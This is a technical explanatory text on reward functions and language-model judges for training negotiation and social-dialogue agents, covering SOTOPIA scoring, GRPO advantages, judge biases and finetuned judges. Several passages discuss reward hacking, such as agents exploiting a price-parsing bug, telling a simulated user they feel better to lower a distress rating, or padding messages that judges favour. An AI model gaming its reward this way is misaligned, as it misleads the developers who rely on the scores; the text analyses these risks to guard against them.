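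For the bicycle, B is 160 and C is 100, so the correct reward is (160 − 130) ÷ 60 = 0.5. The table shows the formula's result for other readings of the same conversation.

| Reading | P | Before clipping | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed price | 130 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First number | 200 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Last number | 20 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Agreed price minus the value of the lock | 110 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

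The 2.33 shows that the program misread something, because a buyer can't score above 1 against a seller who never goes below cost. Clipping hides the mistake and gives it the maximum reward. A safer program would reject any price outside the possible range and set the conversation aside for checking. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because they take the price from a tag and their software stops the seller from going below cost.

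Such a mistake would also affect what the agent learns in training. Suppose the agent negotiates four times and pays $130 each time, but the seller mentions the $20 lock in only the fourth conversation. With the last-number rule, the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the GRPO formula turns them into advantages of −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. Training then favors whatever the agent said in the fourth conversation, although it saved no more money than in the others. Over many episodes, the agent could learn to ask about a cheap accessory at the end of every deal.

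### What the denominator rewards

Dividing by |B − C| puts cheap and expensive goods on the same scale. Saving $30 on the bicycle earns 0.5, and so does saving $300 on a motorcycle whose budget and cost differ by $600. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues paid $30 for the $70 cologne, which earns (56 − 30) ÷ 32.76, or about 0.79.

The denominator often makes no difference within a GRPO group, because all the attempts share the same budget and cost, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. It does matter when some attempts receive a fixed penalty, since a penalty of −1 is then equivalent to losing $60 on the bicycle or $600 on the motorcycle. It also matters for average scores, which a few expensive products would otherwise dominate.

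The formula also requires the seller's cost. Researchers know it because they wrote the seller's instructions, but a real shop would keep it secret. A seller can avoid the problem by using only figures it knows. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that bargains with three buyers at once, and divided its profit by the difference between the list price and its own cost:

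R = (P − C) ÷ (list price − C), with a maximum of 1

In one of their examples, a stroller accessory costs the seller $18.75 and has a list price of $34.99. The buyers' hidden budgets are $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. A seller that gets the middle buyer to pay their entire budget earns a reward of 0.44. If the denominator used that buyer's budget instead of the list price, the same sale would earn 1, and the seller would have no reason to look for a buyer with a larger budget. Because of the cap, a sale at $38.37 earns no more reward than one at $34.99.

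Kong and colleagues evaluate sales with a similar ratio, using the seller's lowest acceptable price instead of the cost and clipping the result between 0 and 1. A sale far below that price scores 0, the same as a sale at it, so the ratio can't show a loss. They also describe a higher ratio as better for the buyer, although their formula rises with the sale price. This is only confusing in an evaluation, but a reward with the same error would train a seller to accept low prices.

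### What no deal is worth

No deal earns a reward of 0, the same as paying the full $160 for the bicycle, so any lower price is better than no deal.

The reward for no deal also determines how much risk a buyer should take. Suppose the seller offers $130, which would earn a reward of 0.5, and the buyer considers holding out for $115, which would earn 0.75, at the risk of losing the sale. If the no-deal reward is 0, holding out has the higher expected reward when its chance of success is above two in three. That threshold rises to 80% if the no-deal reward is −0.5 and falls to 50% if it is 0.25. A developer who wants a more cautious or bolder negotiator can adjust this number without changing the rest of the formula.

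Sometimes no price is acceptable to both sides. If the bicycle had cost the seller $170, a buyer with $160 should leave without buying. A sale at $170, the lowest possible price, would score (160 − 170) ÷ 10 = −1, and clipping sets the score for every higher price to −1 as well. Liu and colleagues describe this as a graded penalty, but it is always −1 when the seller's cost exceeds the budget. This makes leaving the best choice, though it doesn't distinguish a small overspend from a large one.

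An average reward depends on both how often an agent reaches a deal and how good its deals are. Zhang and colleagues report the two separately for negotiations in which a deal was possible. They also divide the agent's gain by the gap between the two sides' limits and score negotiations without a deal as 0. The average score is therefore the deal rate multiplied by the average share of the gap won per deal.

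| Agent | Deal rate | Share won per deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

If every deal earned a reward of 1, Doubao would rank first, although it won much less per deal than Claude or GLM. GLM won the most per deal but lost its lead because it closed fewer deals.

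Penalties can also make an average reward harder to interpret. Before training, Liu and colleagues' buyer won about 24% of the gap in the deals it made, but its average reward was 0.013. Offers above budget ended about 10% of its negotiations, and the one-point penalty for each cancelled out much of what it had gained.

### Goals without a natural number

A developer can sometimes create a number by assigning values to items. Lewis and colleagues did this by giving each player private point values for books, hats and balls. In a simpler case, valuing the bicycle lock at $20 raises the buyer's reward from 0.5 to 0.83, as the table above shows. That value may not suit every buyer, since one who already owns a good lock gains nothing from a second. Assigning values also works only when the goal breaks down into countable items.

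Another option is to ask a participant for a number. In Car Dealer, the closing line asks for the buyer's probability of buying. A training program for emotional support could ask the simulated user to rate their distress from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, and use the drop as the reward. Code can parse the rating without error, but the rating is a language model's opinion about how a fictional person feels. The agent might lower the rating by giving real comfort or just by telling the user that they must be feeling better.

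Zhang and colleagues call negotiation "semi-verifiable" because a program can check whether there was a deal and at what price, but not the quality of the reasoning and language that led to it. A goal such as comfort has no price to extract, so a person or a model has to read the conversation and judge how well the goal was met.

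## Asking a prompted language model to judge

A prompted judge needs no labelled conversations, only a prompt, which usually has five parts.

| Part of the prompt | Content for the bicycle sale |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Two strangers negotiate over a second-hand bicycle |
| Goal | Buy it as cheaply as possible, and never for more than $160 |
| Transcript | Every message in order, labelled by speaker |
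| Scale | Whole numbers from 0 to 10, with the meaning of 0 and 10 |
| Output format | A field for the reasoning, then a field for the score |

The judge returns a few sentences of reasoning and a number, and the software uses the number as the reward.

That number depends heavily on how the developer words the scale. Suppose one prompt defines 10 as buying the bicycle within the limit and 0 as overspending or failing to buy. The sale at $130 then scores 10. Another prompt gives the judge the seller's cost of $100 and defines 10 as a sale at that price and 0 as a sale at $160 or no sale. The same conversation now scores 5, or about 8 if the judge subtracts the value of the lock from the price. Both prompts are reasonable, and the judge applies both correctly. The scores differ because the buyer wants to stay within a limit and also to pay a low price, and each prompt scores only one of these.

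The prompt's wording also affects training. If one negotiation ends without a deal and three end in purchases at $130, $130 and $100, the first prompt gives scores of 0, 10, 10 and 10. The GRPO advantages are −1.73 for the failure and +0.58 for each purchase, so training does not favor paying $100 over paying $130. The second prompt gives 0, 5, 5 and 10, and only the $100 purchase gets a positive advantage.

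### The seven scores in SOTOPIA

Many later projects have reused the judge from *SOTOPIA*. To score goal completion, GPT-4 restates the character's goal, analyses how far the character achieved it, and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt describes 0 as minimal achievement and 10 as complete achievement, but does not define the values in between.

Six other scores measure how the conversation helped or harmed the character in other ways. Believability measures whether the character behaved naturally and in keeping with its profile, and the judge must check for needless repetition and excessive politeness. Knowledge measures whether the character learned something new and important. The scores for relationships and for money and material benefits can go up or down. The scores for keeping secrets and following social rules can only go down, because the designers treat both as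 a baseline.

Human raters received the same definitions along with worked examples, several of which cover ambiguities like the one in the bicycle sale. In a car purchase, for instance, paying the target price is the standard goal and getting the lowest price is a stretch goal. Raters could give some credit for effort towards a goal the character didn't reach. They were also told to score the relationship 0 or 1 if the characters merely reached an agreement, since a 5 means something like strangers becoming best friends. The prompts printed for GPT-4 don't include these examples.

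### How closely GPT-4 matched people in 2023

*SOTOPIA* compared GPT-4's scores with the average human scores. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Score | Range | Correlation when models played the characters | Correlation when people played them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
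| Money and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | not reported |

GPT-4 agreed with human raters most closely on goal completion, the only score for which the team recommended using it in place of human raters when people played the characters. The correlation was 0.71, so GPT-4's scores accounted for only about half of the variation in the human scores. Some of the remaining variation came from disagreement among the human raters. Their kappa for goal completion was 0.382 after the team grouped the scale into five equal bands, which implies that two raters chose the same band only about half the time.

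The correlation may also overstate how useful the judge was for training. The team calculated it across many scenarios, some much harder than others, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising which goals were difficult. That ability doesn't help in GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same scenario.

When GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score, but the size of the gap varied. For goal completion, it gave characters played by GPT-3.5 an average of 6.45, while people gave them 5.19. The averages were 5.38 and 4.27 for Llama 2's characters, and 7.62 and 7.30 for GPT-4's own. These gaps are approximate because people rated only a sample of the conversations. On 20 especially hard tasks in which GPT-4 played against people, the GPT-4 judge gave it a lower score than human raters did, 4.85 compared with 5.25. A developer therefore can't correct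 such a judge by subtracting a fixed amount.

The choice of model mattered enormously. Llama 2, given the same job, reached a correlation of only 0.24 on goal completion.

### Judges in recent work

Later projects have replaced GPT-4 with newer models but often rely on the 2023 comparison for validation. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, train an agent with scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and evaluate it with GPT-4o. They justify GPT-4o by citing studies that include the original *SOTOPIA* comparison, which tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Because they use different models for training and evaluation, the evaluation might at least expose a preference peculiar to the training judge. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, use GPT-5 for both, so any such preference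 would raise both the reward and the final result.

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked their judge more thoroughly in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*. They trained small models to write down guesses about both speakers' thoughts and wishes before replying. The average goal score from their main judge, GPT-5-mini, was steady across three runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. They also had three other models score the same conversations. The table shows the average goal scores on the hard *SOTOPIA* scenarios for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B.

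| Judge | Untrained | Trained to write the guesses | Trained to write the guesses and the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.26 | 6.30 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.48 | 6.10 | 5.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 3.80 | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| Qwen3 | 5.36 | 6.44 | 6.41 |

Every judge scored the trained agents higher than the untrained ones, which is good evidence of a real improvement in whatever the judges all measure. They split evenly on which kind of training was better, so a study with only one judge could have favored either. Across all the agents, average goal scores for the same conversations differed by up to 2.2 points between judges. On knowledge, Gemini gave one untrained agent 6.86 and DeepSeek gave it 1.73. The correlation between any two judges' scores was between 0.58 and 0.68.

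Three people checked GPT-5-mini's reasoning in 25 cases. By majority vote, they found it valid in 84% of cases for goal completion, 96% for knowledge and 100% for relationship. This is an easier test than the one in 2023, because they read the judge's argument instead of scoring the conversation themselves, and a persuasive argument can lead people to accept a score they wouldn't have given. Four invalid explanations out of 25 is also quite a lot for goal completion, the score that matters most.

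### Turning answers in words into a reward

A judge doesn't have to produce the number itself. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, had it choose a sentence and let software convert the sentence into a reward. In their system, PPDPP, a small trained model picks a strategy for each turn, such as asking a question or offering reassurance, and an untrained language model writes the message. After every turn a judge, GPT-3.5, assesses the conversation so far. For emotional support, it must choose one of four answers:

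| Answer | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | −1 |
| The patient feels the same | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better | 0.5 |
| The patient's issue has been solved | 1 |

The software sends the question to the model ten times, with enough randomness that the answers can vary, and averages the values. Six answers of "better" and four of "solved" give (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7. If the average reaches a threshold of 0.5, the conversation ends as a success and the average becomes the reward for the last turn. Otherwise the agent receives −0.1 for the turn and continues, up to eight turns in total. If it hasn't succeeded by then, the last average becomes the final reward.

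If we ignore a very slight discount for time, a conversation that succeeds on turn 4 with an average of 0.7 scores 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.4. The same success on turn 8 scores 0. A conversation that runs to turn 8 and leaves the patient feeling the same scores −0.7 − 0.5 = −1.2. The penalty therefore encourages brevity, but a late success still scores higher than a failure.

Deng and colleagues describe the success threshold in one place as a value the average score must reach and in another as one it must exceed. In the emotional support task, ten answers of "better" average exactly 0.5, which is the threshold, so the conversation is a success under the first rule and unfinished under the second. The tutoring and bargaining tasks set the threshold at 1, the highest possible average, so only the first rule works for them. Under that rule, an emotional support conversation counts as a complete success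 when the patient feels better but still has the problem.

The tutoring task uses the same four values to score a student's translation of an English sentence into Italian, from −1 for wrong to 1 for fully correct. The threshold is 1, so the translation passes only if all ten answers are 1.

In bargaining, the judge first decides whether the two sides have a deal and, if they do, then extracts the price. Two worked examples show the difference between an accepted price and an offer. "Sure, let's meet at $15" completes a deal, while "I can sell it to you for $15" leaves the buyer to reply. Again all ten answers must agree. The reward then comes from a formula:

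reward = (agreed price − seller's target) ÷ (buyer's target − seller's target)

If the bicycle buyer's target is its opening offer of $120 and the seller's is the asking price of $200, a sale at $130 gives the buyer a score of (130 − 200) ÷ (120 − 200) = 0.875. The judge outputs only the price, so the lock doesn't affect the score.

Deng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and found that using ten answers instead of one raised its F1 score from 0.882 to 0.934 for emotional support, from 0.903 to 0.946 for tutoring and from 0.914 to 0.937 for bargaining. They also trained agents with a single answer as the reward, while still using ten answers to decide when a conversation should end. Averaging ten answers for the reward instead raised the success rate from 83.1% to 84.6% for emotional support and from 79.7% to 84.1% for tutoring. With test sets this small, these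 gaps amount to two and five conversations. The gain in bargaining was more convincing, as the average result on the price formula rose from 0.262 to 0.338.

The same kind of judge decided what counted as success in these tests, so the human comparisons provide a separate check. People preferred PPDPP's emotional support to a rival system's overall, by 34% to 24%, and preferred its suggestions by 52% to 12%. But they found the rival more comforting, by 27% to 14%. That fits the judge's question, which asks whether the patient's issue has been solved.

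### When all eight conversations score 8

Suppose an agent attempts the same scenario eight times and the judge gives every conversation an 8. Because the scores are tied, all eight advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing, even if a person could easily rank the conversations. The fewer different scores a judge uses in practice, the more often this happens.

A nearly tied group can be worse than a tied one. If one of the eight conversations gets a 9 and the others get an 8, the mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. That one-point difference gives the higher-scoring conversation an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

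A one-point difference in the judge's score may reflect only trivial differences in the text. Wang and colleagues took 50 dialogues and made eight versions of each that differed only in details such as an extra space, a changed punctuation mark or one replaced word. The judge's scores for the eight versions had a variance of up to 0.6, or a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points.

One solution is to ignore the goal score when it barely varies. The agent writes eight alternative replies at the same point in a conversation, and the judge scores goal completion after each. If the variance of those scores is 0.3 or less, the software discards them and uses a different reward, which measures how well each reply carries out the strategy the agent wrote beforehand. Eight whole-number scores within one point of each other always have a variance below 0.3, so the agent is never trained on a one-point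 difference alone. Of the several thresholds tested, 0.3 gave the best results. Removing the replacement reward lowered the final goal score only slightly, from 7.63 to 7.50, which suggests that this reward helps but isn't essential.

Averaging repeated answers also breaks ties. PPDPP's four values become 41 possible averages when the judge answers ten times. This adds real information if the judge's answers vary more for some conversations than others, but it can't reveal a difference that doesn't affect the judge's answers. Asking ten times per turn also requires up to 80 answers for an eight-turn conversation.

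A third remedy is to have the judge compare conversations directly. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses direct comparison to rank guesses about what a user wants. A model compares the guesses two at a time, with ties allowed, and the software counts wins and losses. Comparing every pair among eight conversations would take 28 judgements instead of eight, and each would require the judge to read two transcripts.

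### Other choices in the prompt

People can check the answer to a yes-or-no question more easily than a score from 0 to 10. Jiang and colleagues use such questions to filter individual messages, asking GPT-5 whether each one is natural, shows some reasoning, follows the format and avoids faults such as repeating the instructions. But a list of yes-or-no questions can be too easy to satisfy. For example, any purchase of the bicycle between $100 and $160 scores three out of three on "Did they agree on a sale?", "Was the price within the limit?" and "Was it below the asking price?"

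*SOTOPIA* also tested a prompt that described each part of a long scale in detail. For example, it defined −5 to −3 on the relationship scale as a significant decline with growing conflict. GPT-4's correlation with human scores stayed at 0.71 for goal completion, but fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability and from 0.33 to −0.59 for social rules. Human raters who used detailed criteria in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* had high agreement, but they had also practised together and refined the wording when they disagreed, whereas GPT-4 only received a longer prompt.

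A developer with several criteria can ask about them all in one call or make a separate call for each. One call takes less compute because the judge reads the transcript only once. However, the model writes its answers in sequence, so a favorable assessment of the first criterion can influence the next. Wang and colleagues use separate prompts to judge goal completion, the strategy's likely outcome, the strategy's completeness and how well the reply follows the strategy. Separate calls prevent one answer from influencing another, though the same model's biases may still affect all of them.

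The order of reasoning and score also matters, because reasoning written after the score can only justify it. *SOTOPIA* therefore puts the reasoning first, which also lets people inspect it when a score looks wrong. PPDPP's judge writes no reasoning and still agreed well with human labels, but it had only two or four possible answers. Written reasoning probably helps less with a simple question, such as whether there is a deal, than with a score from 0 to 10.

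The information given to the judge can matter more than any of this. A judge that doesn't know the buyer's private limit can't tell whether $130 is a good price for the buyer, and one that doesn't know the seller's true cost may believe a false claim that the seller is losing money. *SOTOPIA* showed its human raters both characters' full goals and backgrounds. PPDPP's tutoring prompt contains the English sentence but not the correct Italian one, so the judge has to translate it. GPT-3.5 managed this, but two smaller open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, failed, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a lack of Italian in their training. If the prompt included the correct translation, much of the task would be comparing the student's answer with it.

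### Biases of an untrained-against judge

A judge is biased if features unrelated to the goal raise or lower its scores. Message length could cause such bias, since a long message can look thorough. In the hard *SOTOPIA* tasks, GPT-4's characters averaged 45.5 words per turn and people averaged 16.8. The GPT-4 judge still gave the people who played against GPT-4 a higher goal score than it gave GPT-4, 5.95 to 4.85. Human raters gave scores slightly further apart, 6.53 to 5.25. The judge may have favored the longer messages a little, but not enough to change which side scored higher.

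When Hwang and colleagues allowed longer conversations, their trained agent's goal scores rose and the untrained agent's fell. They suggest that the untrained agent kept repeating the same argument and that the judge gave it lower scores as a result.

The hard *SOTOPIA* tasks also help test whether a judge favors its own phrasing, because GPT-4 was judging GPT-4. It ranked its own characters below the people, as human raters did. The scores collected by Hwang and colleagues allow a similar check for models from the same family. Three judges from other companies scored the untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent 0.82 to 1.04 points above the untrained Llama 3.1 8B agent, while the Qwen3 judge scored it only 0.43 points above. Qwen3 therefore showed no sign of favoring the related model, though a few pairs of models can't rule out the bias in general.

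Agreeable endings are harder to assess because successful conversations often end warmly too. GPT-5-mini's scores for goal completion and relationship had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.28 in the conversations of Hwang and colleagues' agents, so this judge wasn't simply giving pleasant conversations a high goal score. But judges may still score compromises generously. Jiang and colleagues think their agents learned to look for middle ground partly because the judge gives higher partial scores when each side gets something. Whether that is a bias depends on the goal. If a buyer's goal is to get a bicycle at a low price, splitting the difference to keep the seller happy works against it.

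The clearest bias in the 2023 comparison was leniency towards misconduct. GPT-4's scores for secrets and social rules were often well above the highest human score. On average, it deducted 0.07 to 0.11 points from three models for breaking social rules, while people deducted 0.36 to 0.67. Newer judges may be stricter, but Jiang and colleagues found that every agent they tested scored close to zero on secrets, with no meaningful variation, and a score that varies so little can't discourage an agent from giving away a secret.

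## Training a model to give the score

A developer can adjust a prompted judge only by rewording its instructions or switching models. A developer makes a finetuned judge by collecting conversations already labeled with a score or verdict and training a model to reproduce those labels. The finished judge is often small enough to run on the developer's own computers.

### Where the labels come from

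Human ratings come closest to what most developers want to measure, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

Recorded outcomes, such as whether a customer bought the product, cost almost nothing if a company already keeps the records, but they are a less reliable guide to how well any single conversation went. One customer may have decided to buy before the conversation began, and another may turn down an excellent agent because the product costs too much. These differences mostly average out over thousands of conversations. But if the company sends its keenest customers to one sales team, they don't average out, and the judge may learn to reward that team's phrasing.

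The third source is a stronger model's scores. Training a small model on a larger model's outputs is called distillation. The larger model can produce thousands of labels in hours, but the small judge also learns the larger model's biases. If the larger model scores compromises too generously, the small judge will too.

Developers can also combine labels from people and programs. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges on about 26,000 pairs of responses, each labeled with the better one. People chose the better response in some pairs, and a program determined it in others by checking the responses against a known solution.

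### Three ways to measure the error

Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the judge's output gets further from the label. For labels on a scale, the usual choice is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − label)²

If the label for the bicycle sale is 5, a prediction of 7 has a loss of 4 and a prediction of 6 has a loss of 1. This loss works well when raters are inconsistent. If three raters give a conversation 4, 4 and 10, the prediction with the lowest average loss is their mean, 6. But no rater gave it a 6, so the average can hide a real disagreement, for instance between raters who count the free lock and raters who don't.

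For labels that only record success or failure, the judge outputs a probability of success, p, and training uses the cross-entropy:

loss = −ln p after a success, and −ln(1 − p) after a failure

A prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the customer buys and 1.61 if the customer leaves. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 4.61 if the customer leaves, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The average loss is lowest when the prediction matches the real frequency. If 30% of similar conversations end in a sale, the best prediction is 0.3. Developers can use the predicted probability as the reward, which avoids many of the ties that a yes-or-no score produces.

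The third loss is for labels that say which of two conversations is better:

loss = −ln σ(score of the better one − score of the other), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the judge gives the better conversation 2 and the other 1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also have a loss of 0.31. A single score from such a judge means little by itself, so a developer can't treat everything above 5 as a success. This isn't a problem in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean.

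### Giving each message a share of the credit

All three losses can train a judge to score whole conversations. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge to score single messages, so that an agent could learn which of its messages had helped. They started with conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself in 100 social scenarios.

GPT-4o then read each finished conversation, along with one character's goal, and rated how much each of that character's messages had contributed to the goal. A message with no effect got 0, one with a moderate effect got 1 or 2, and one with a significant effect got 3. The instructions asked for lower ratings if the other character had reacted coolly, and for at most 1 once the goal was already achieved. Yu and colleagues converted each rating into a share between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the goal score for the whole conversation:

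message reward = share × final score

Suppose the bicycle buyer's final score is 5, and GPT-4o rates the first of the buyer's two messages, "I can do 120", as 1 and the second, "130, and I'll pick it up today", as 3. The shares are 1/3 and 1, so the rewards are 1.67 and 5. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so two important messages can both receive the full score. But no message can receive less than 0 on the goal scale, so a blunder that nearly loses the sale can receive the same reward as a greeting.

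Yu and colleagues repeated this for two other *SOTOPIA* dimensions, relationship and knowledge. They rescaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and took the average. The table shows this calculation for the buyer's second message, using made-up rewards and ranges.

| Dimension | Message reward | Lowest and highest in the data | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5 | 0 and 10 | 0.5 |
| Relationship | 1 | −5 and 5 | 0.6 |
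| Knowledge | 2 | 0 and 10 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 0.43 |

The lowest and highest values used for rescaling need to come from many conversations. If they came from a single conversation, the final score would cancel out, and the best message in a failed negotiation would get the same reward as the best message in a successful one.

Finally, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to predict the average by minimising the squared error. Its input is only the conversation up to and including the message, so it has to estimate how useful the message will turn out to be.

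### Why single messages favor a trained scorer

During the agent's training, the scorer has to rate messages before the conversation continues. At each point in a conversation, the agent writes 16 alternative messages, and GRPO compares their scores. To judge them with hindsight, the software would have to play out all 16 conversations, and do so again at every later message. The trained scorer rates each alternative immediately, using what it has learned about how similar messages worked out. Training it took five hours on four graphics processors, compared with about 24 hours on eight for the agent's reinforcement learning.

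A prompted judge can also score messages without seeing how the conversation ends, as Wang and colleagues' judge does. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of label by having a language model rate messages during the conversation, then training a scorer and an agent in the usual way. The agent's goal score on the hard *SOTOPIA* scenarios was 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. An agent trained using labels made after the conversation scored 7.81. So the small model's main advantage seems to be that its labels contain information about the ending.

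In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that a language model's division of credit is retrospective and has no theoretical basis. They use Shapley values from game theory, which divide a joint result by crediting each contribution with the average amount it adds to different combinations of the others.

Another approach gives each token its own reward without finetuning a judge. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask an ordinary language model whether a response meets a criterion, then calculate how strongly each token influenced the verdict. Each token's reward is its share of that influence multiplied by the final score. This takes one extra calculation, but it requires access to the judge's weights, which closed-model providers don't give. With Llama 3.1 8B on academic questions, the method scored 68.9, compared with 65.9 for training on one score per response.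 These were long single answers that the judge could see in full. In a negotiation, the rewards still couldn't be calculated until the conversation ended.

### Results and ablations

With GPT-4o as the partner and the judge, the trained agent had a goal score of 7.17 on the 14 hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the agent's place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on the full set, at 8.42, and Feng and colleagues later reached 8.43 with another 7-billion-parameter model.

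Yu and colleagues argue that their method must do more than distil GPT-4o, because the agent surpassed it. This is plausible because judging a message can be easier than writing a good one. But GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the agent may partly have learned to write messages that GPT-4o scores highly. The agent's lead over GPT-4o on the hard scenarios is also small. In a separate comparison with the same partner and judge, the agent scored 7.39, which differs from its other score by about as much as that lead.

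The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, used the imitation-trained agent as the partner. With this partner, the full method scored 7.81 on the hard scenarios and 8.57 on the full set.

| Reward used in training | Goal score on the hard scenarios |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| Goal, equal credit for every message | 5.61 |
| Goal, all credit to one key message | 6.64 |
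| Goal, shares that add up to the final score | 6.74 |
| Goal, separate share for each message | 7.21 |
| Relationship, separate share for each message | 7.24 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |
| Goal, relationship, knowledge and believability | 6.30 |

Equal credit made the agent worse than imitation alone, probably because a scorer trained on equal credit learns to predict the conversation's result, which depends mostly on what has already happened. The 16 alternatives share that history, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that noise.

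Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal. Yu and colleagues suggest that relationship and knowledge keep the conversation flowing, and that combining several imperfect signals makes the scorer more robust. However, the gain from combining them was fragile. Doubling the weight of any one of the three dimensions lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and doubling the goal's weight lowered it most.

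The scorers ranked quite differently when Yu and colleagues used them only to pick the best of several messages from the imitation-trained agent. The scorer trained on shares that add up to the final score did best, at 7.20, while the combined scorer reached 6.85, the third-lowest of eight results. How well a scorer picks messages is therefore a poor guide to how well it trains an agent.

### Checks by people and other judges

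Four trained annotators from the research team scored 28 conversations for each agent without knowing which method had produced the agent. *SOTOPIA-π*, the earlier method in the table, trains an agent on its own highest-scoring conversations.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Judge–human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
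| Full method | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09, too little to distinguish from chance with 28 conversations. The gain over *SOTOPIA-π* is more convincing, though it was 0.48 in the human scores and 0.97 in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's averages match those from the larger test, so the gaps between its scores and the human scores are approximate. The correlation between the two sets of scores was highest for the full method, at 0.87. Correlation can rise while the gap widens, because overscoring every conversation by the same amount does not affect it.

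Four other judges, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, also preferred the full method to the goal reward alone, by between 0.56 and 0.90 points. Yu and colleagues take this agreement, and similar results with five different partners, as evidence against reward hacking. The human scores weaken that conclusion, because people barely noticed an improvement that all five judges put at more than half a point. The judges may share a preference, possibly for longer messages. The agent's messages averaged 77 words after training with the full method, compared with 52 for the goal reward alone and 37 for imitation.

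The labels for single messages were more reliable. Across 20 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with those of four people, whose ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with one another. So GPT-4o was good at identifying which messages mattered, even if it overestimated how well the conversations went.

The reward also did not measure whether the agent kept secrets. On the full set, the average penalty for revealing them rose from 0.09 points for the imitation-trained agent to 0.61 for the full method.

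### A judge or a task-specific classifier?

A general model can follow a new instruction, such as counting the bicycle lock as part of the price. Huang, Qu and colleagues argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) that finetuning largely destroys this ability and turns the model into a classifier for one task. They tested four public judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which were finetuned on verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or people.

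The judges did well on the tests their own developers had made. Prometheus, which scores one response at a time, correlated at 0.86 with the labels on its own test, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues asked Prometheus to choose between two responses from JudgeLM's test, it was right only 25% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 84% of the time. Scoring each response separately and comparing the scores raised Prometheus's accuracy to 54%, so the unfamiliar format caused much of the failure. On conversations with several turns, which none of the four judges had trained on, they were right 49% to 55% of the time and GPT-4 67%.

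Another test paired a correct response with an incorrect one that looked better, for example by being longer or more fluent. The finetuned judges chose the correct response in 17% to 47% of cases, which is worse than chance, while GPT-4 did so in 64% to 77%. A judge with this weakness might prefer a buyer who argues elegantly but overpays to one who gets a good price with a short, plain message.

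Changing the instructions made little difference. When Huang and colleagues prompted Auto-J to check specifically for false statements in dialogue, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 64.5% under its usual instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format even when prompted to reason before answering.

To test the classifier idea, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can't generate text, on the same labels. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, while a 7-billion-parameter language model trained in the usual way reached 82.4%. The two models' verdicts resembled each other more than they resembled GPT-4's. DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's test, probably because it can read only 512 tokens and many of the examples were longer. Most negotiations would also be too long for it.

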